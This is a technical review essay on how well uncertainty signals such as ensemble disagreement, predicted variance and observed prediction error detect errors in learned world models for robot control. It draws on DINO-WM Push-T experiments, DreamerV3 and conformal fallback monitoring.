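Suppose a robot has fallen and will earn no more reward, but the model predicts that it will be walking again on the next step and will earn 1 per step from then on. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, walking is worth 100, so this single transition overstates the return by 0.99 × 100 = 99. The later predictions may all be accurate for a walking robot, in which case low uncertainty about them is correct.

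If disagreement on the bad transition is 0.5, the penalty weight λ must be 198 to cover the error. With that weight, a disagreement of 0.01 during normal walking adds a penalty of 1.98 per step, which is more than the reward for walking. A cut-off such as MOReL's would work better, because it only has to detect one bad transition to discard the rest of the rollout. Compounding trust, as Wen and colleagues propose, would also preserve an early warning, but the rollouts from familiar states gave none.

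Berger and colleagues did not measure the one-step error at each imagined state, so it is unclear whether disagreement was high on the transitions that mattered. The agents also collected their own experience, and none trained with an uncertainty penalty.

### Predicting how a block will move

*Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) studied a different design, DINO-WM. Its encoder is DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network that stays frozen during training. A smaller network, the predictor, learns to predict the encoder's output for the next camera frame. In the Push-T task, a round pusher moves a T-shaped block across a surface. The predictor receives the last three frames, the pusher's position and velocity, and the actions, so its only information about the block comes from the images.

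This predictor outputs a single latent state without a predicted variance, so Khan and Šiljak trained three predictors and measured their disagreement instead. They also trained a probe, a small network that estimates the block's position from a latent state. On held-out recordings, the probe's typical error was 2.7 pixels, for a block 120 pixels wide. Physical error is the distance between the probe's estimate from a predicted latent state and the block's true position in the simulator.

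The experiment uses the predictors in two ways. In an open-loop rollout, they receive one real frame and then their own predictions for up to 50 steps, as in planning. In monitoring, they predict one step ahead from the last three real frames. If the floor becomes slippery halfway through an open-loop rollout, the predictions can't change, because the model receives no image of the block on the new floor. Khan and Šiljak therefore tested changes to the world only in monitoring.

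With nothing changed, disagreement ranked one-step physical errors fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.56. In open-loop rollouts, the correlation among predictions at the same step number fell to 0.22 by step 15 and to between 0.1 and 0.2 by step 50. Pooling all the steps raises the correlation, but a simple step counter then ranks the errors just as well.

Disagreement kept growing roughly in line with the number of steps, so the cause is not the attractor that Berger and colleagues describe. But disagreement no longer identified which rollouts were worse. It also ranked latent-state errors far better than physical errors, so a test that measures only latent error can make an uncertainty signal look more useful than it is.

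One of their open-loop tests comes closer to offline policy optimisation because it used actions unlike those in the recordings. After ten steps, the average physical error was 99 pixels for these actions and 38 for familiar ones, but disagreement was only 1.2 times as high. By step 50, disagreement was lower for the unfamiliar actions. A penalty based on disagreement would have been too weak to reflect the extra error, even though no optimiser had chosen these actions to exploit the model.

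### The slippery floor

For the monitoring tests, Khan and Šiljak ran 200 pairs of rollouts. Both rollouts in a pair had the same starting state and actions, but the world changed partway through one of them. The table shows each quantity as a multiple of its value in the unchanged rollout. Observed error is the distance between the predicted latent state and the latent state of the actual frame.

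| Change | Physical error | Disagreement | Observed error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slippery floor, so the block keeps sliding | 2.79 | 0.77 | 2.08 |
| Friction between pusher and block raised from 0 to 2 | 1.45 | 1.07 | 1.30 |
| Block shoved 80 pixels | 11.2 | 1.00 | 5.08 |
| Different lighting | 1.04 | 1.13 | – |

Disagreement rose most for the lighting change, which does not affect the physics. (The 1.04 in that row comes from the probe's small errors on the relit images.) The shove came after the last frame the model had received, so disagreement could not reflect it immediately. Two steps later, when all the relevant images showed the displaced block, disagreement had fallen to 0.74. An alarm set to go off in 5% of unchanged rollouts went off in only 2% of rollouts with the slippery floor.

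Disagreement normally rises when the block moves more. The slippery floor nearly doubled the block's movement, which makes the drop in disagreement more surprising. The drop was larger when Khan and Šiljak compared only steps with similar movement.

To find the cause, they trained a classifier on the frozen features. It distinguished the slippery floor from the normal one with an AUROC of 0.77, so the encoder had preserved some evidence of the change. They then replaced the two earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removes all evidence of motion. On the slippery floor, this reduced the latent error of the released DINO-WM model by 2.5% and raised that of the three new predictors by 2% to 3%. Earlier frames from an unrelated rollout raised the error by 6% to 65% across the models and floors. The predictors therefore use what the earlier frames show but make almost no use of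 the block's motion between them.

This happens because, on the normal floor used for training, the block moves only while the pusher touches it. The current frame and the action therefore nearly determine the next frame, and a predictor gains little by learning to measure the block's speed. On the slippery floor, all three predictors make the same mistake of not anticipating the slide, so their predictions agree.

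That explains why disagreement did not rise, but not why it fell. It may have fallen because a sliding or shoved block is more often out of the pusher's reach, and all three predictors can easily predict that an untouched block will stay where it is. Khan and Šiljak did not test this.

### Three under-trained predictors

The new predictors were trained for only about 5% as many steps as the released model and on 21% as many episodes, and their held-out error was more than twice as high. Longer training could change how often alarms occur. The released model makes equally little use of the block's motion, so short training isn't the cause of that weakness. But because the released model is a single model, it has no disagreement to measure, and it is unknown whether a fully trained ensemble would also become more confident on a slippery floor.

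Khan and Šiljak argue that a more diverse ensemble would not help, because its members can't disagree about a change that none of them represents. This is right if the new members also ignore the block's motion, but members with a different architecture or training data might not ignore it. All the results come from one task with a deterministic simulator.

A related experiment suggests the problem isn't limited to DINO-WM. In *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026) varied the friction under a simulated walker controlled by DreamerV3. As friction fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the real reward per episode fell from about 650 to about 200. They also measured how far each imagined step departed from constant-velocity motion, which barely changed across the friction levels. But the model received only five real observations before each rollout, less than one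 stride, which may not have been enough to reveal the friction.

### Testing the effects of actions

A policy depends on the model's predictions of what an action will change. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested these predictions by running the same five-step action sequences in the simulator and the model and comparing their effects on a cheetah's forward speed. The speed came from a simple readout of the latent state.

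Three copies of LeWorldModel, which learns from video without rewards, predicted the effects of actions badly. The readout recovered the cheetah's current speed with an R² of about 0.6, but for the predicted effects of actions, R² was between −3.4 and −6.3, where predicting no effect would score 0. The overall change in the latent state was close to the right direction, but the part related to speed pointed in an almost unrelated direction and was 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. Average latent error would have made these predictions look much better than they were. However, the readout recovered the effects only weakly even from real end states, with an R² below 0.2.

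Some models and runs avoided the severe failure. Five PreJEPA predictors, which share a frozen DINOv2 encoder, predicted almost none of the effect instead of a wrong one. On a second task, spinning an object with a finger, only one of three LeWorldModel runs did worse than predicting no effect. On both tasks, every model tested still predicted the outcome less accurately than the same readout applied to the real end state.

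A world model can predict rewards accurately and still make this kind of error. Among five sizes of TD-MPC2, another family of world models, those with larger errors in the predicted task variables tended to earn lower real returns (rank correlation −0.90), even though their reward prediction errors stayed small. Five related models on one task are too few to establish a general rule.

Vakalis also tested whether the PreJEPA ensemble's disagreement tracked latent error. The rank correlation between them was 0.678 when the actions came from a task policy and 0.027 when they were random. The predicted latent states moved towards the training data, as they would if drawn to an attractor, but they did not meet all the criteria Vakalis had set in advance.

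Adding distance from the training data seemed a natural fix. For PreJEPA, an equal mix of disagreement and distance raised the rank correlation with error by 0.024. Vakalis then applied the same formula to two other types of model:

| Uncertainty signal | TD-MPC2 | LeWorldModel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disagreement | 0.776 | 0.417 |
| Equal mix | 0.756 | 0.388 |
| Distance alone | 0.521 | 0.140 |

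The mix did slightly worse than disagreement on both, and distance alone did much worse. Distance is the only signal in the table that a single model could provide, and its poor result suggests that a distance measure that works on one latent space may not work on another.

### Which findings apply to a single model

If an imagined rollout reaches a latent state identical to one in the recordings, any uncertainty estimate that depends only on that state and the next action has the same value as it would for the recording, however the rollout got there. This applies to predicted variance, entropy and distance from the data as much as to ensemble disagreement, so using one model instead of five neither causes nor solves the problem. To distinguish the rollout from the recording, an estimate needs some record of the path, such as the eight-transition windows that Kim and Sreenath use or the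 any-step models' predictions from older states.

Another weakness of predicted variance in Dreamer-type models is that a large value may reflect the training method rather than a lack of data. Becker and Neumann (2022) found in *On Uncertainty in Deep State Space Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the usual training method makes these models overestimate the randomness of the environment.

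Comparing each prediction with the state before it can catch some bad transitions. *MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) trains one extra network on real transitions to estimate how far a predicted latent state is from any state that could follow the current one. In two navigation tasks, this network detected DINO-WM's less accurate predictions with AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.69. It can flag an agent that passes through a wall, but not one that turns left when the action was to turn right, because both turns are possible from the current state. Giving the network the action didn't improve detection. Alrasheed and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't recognise errors that resemble valid alternative futures, which are the errors an attractor would produce.

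The best evidence in favour of single-model signals comes from Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*. They trained a model with 350 million parameters, based on Dreamer 4's design, on images from 200 simulated tasks and tested three signals:

- how much a predicted latent state changes when the model decodes it into an image and encodes it again
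- how much the prediction changes during the last steps of the process that generates it
- how much predictions vary with the random seed

All three had a rank correlation of about 0.80 in absolute value with the quality of imagined rollouts on 9,000 held-out sequences. None requires an ensemble or extra training. So image-based models can contain useful information about their own errors.

The correlation may overstate how useful the signals would be during policy training. The raw signals rose with the amount of motion in a scene, as disagreement did in Push-T, so Hansen and Wang divided them by the typical motion in each task. They measured quality as the improvement over a forecast that repeats the last frame, which gets worse as motion increases. Motion therefore affects both the signals and the quality measure and could create some of the correlation, although the signals did detect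 failed rollouts better than motion alone. Because the correlation mixes 200 tasks, a signal can also do well just by separating easy tasks from hard ones. The sequences came from recordings, so the signals were not tested on a policy trained to exploit the model's errors.

They also describe an error that happens before prediction begins. The encoder can turn an unfamiliar scene into the nearest familiar one, for instance by replacing the walls of a new maze with those of a maze from training. If the substitute scene is convincing enough, the later steps of the rollout may look normal.

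A changed floor is a different problem because the policy isn't exploiting an error in the model of the old floor. If the predictor doesn't use the evidence for the change, no readout of its predictions can reveal it, however many predictors there are. During offline training there may be no evidence to use, because all the recordings come from the old floor, and even a perfect penalty would not reflect the change. Recordings with varied friction might teach the model to infer friction from motion. Otherwise, the change can only become apparent when the robot starts to act.

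### Checking predictions against new images

Once a robot is acting, each new image shows how wrong the world model's last prediction was, so measuring this error requires only one model. In the Push-T experiment, this error doubled on the slippery floor while disagreement fell.

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, use this error to decide when a robot should switch to a backup policy. If ẑ is the predicted latent state and z is the one inferred from the new image, the error is the distance between them. Their method, adaptive conformal inference, sets a radius q that should cover the next error about 80% of the time. It takes q from the past errors, at the level that a share 1 − αₜ of them do not exceed, and then adjusts αₜ:

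αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + 0.05 × (0.2 − mₜ)

Here mₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded q and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers αₜ by 0.04, which tends to enlarge the radius, and a success raises αₜ by 0.01. These changes balance when one prediction in five misses.

The robot then finds the lowest safety value among all latent states within the radius of its next prediction. The safety value is a learned estimate of whether the robot can still avoid failure. If the lowest value is too low, the backup policy takes over. The robot is therefore more cautious after its model has made large errors.

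Over T steps, the share of misses differs from 20% by at most 0.85/(0.05T), or 17/T, however the errors arise. That is 1.7 percentage points over 1,000 steps but 17 points over 100 steps. In practice, Cao and Bansal cap the radius, because a very large radius would include latent states that make no physical sense. With the cap and the settings for their simulated robot arm, the guarantee for a 100-step episode allows misses on up to 47% of steps. The guarantee limits how often the radius is too small, not how often the robot fails, and it assumes that the robot's behaviour resembles the calibration data. The backup policy may itself change that behaviour.

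In one test, a simulated car entered a patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Ensemble disagreement did not change, and the car that relied on it hit an obstacle. The observed error jumped at the edge of the patch, and the car that relied on that error steered away in time.

The method also worked on a physical robot arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the camera images arrived late, it rescued about twice as many failing runs as the best alternative. Disagreement did well when the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, because that action was unfamiliar. But disagreement can also cause too much caution. In a simulated task with a similar arm, it was high so often that the robot kept stopping.

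Observed error measures whether a prediction was correct, not whether a place is new. In the maze test by Wen and colleagues, DreamerV3's one-step error was usually lower in the newly opened room than in familiar ones. This is not a fault in a monitor meant to detect prediction errors. A more serious limitation is that the error can be measured only after the robot has acted, which may be too late to prevent a sudden failure.

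Observed error can't score a purely imagined rollout, because no image arrives to compare with the predicted next state. In offline training, observed errors exist only for the recorded transitions. A network could learn to predict these errors for new states and actions, but it would have to extrapolate from the same recordings, as a predicted variance does. A robot can therefore use observed error to stop following a bad policy, but only after offline training has produced one.
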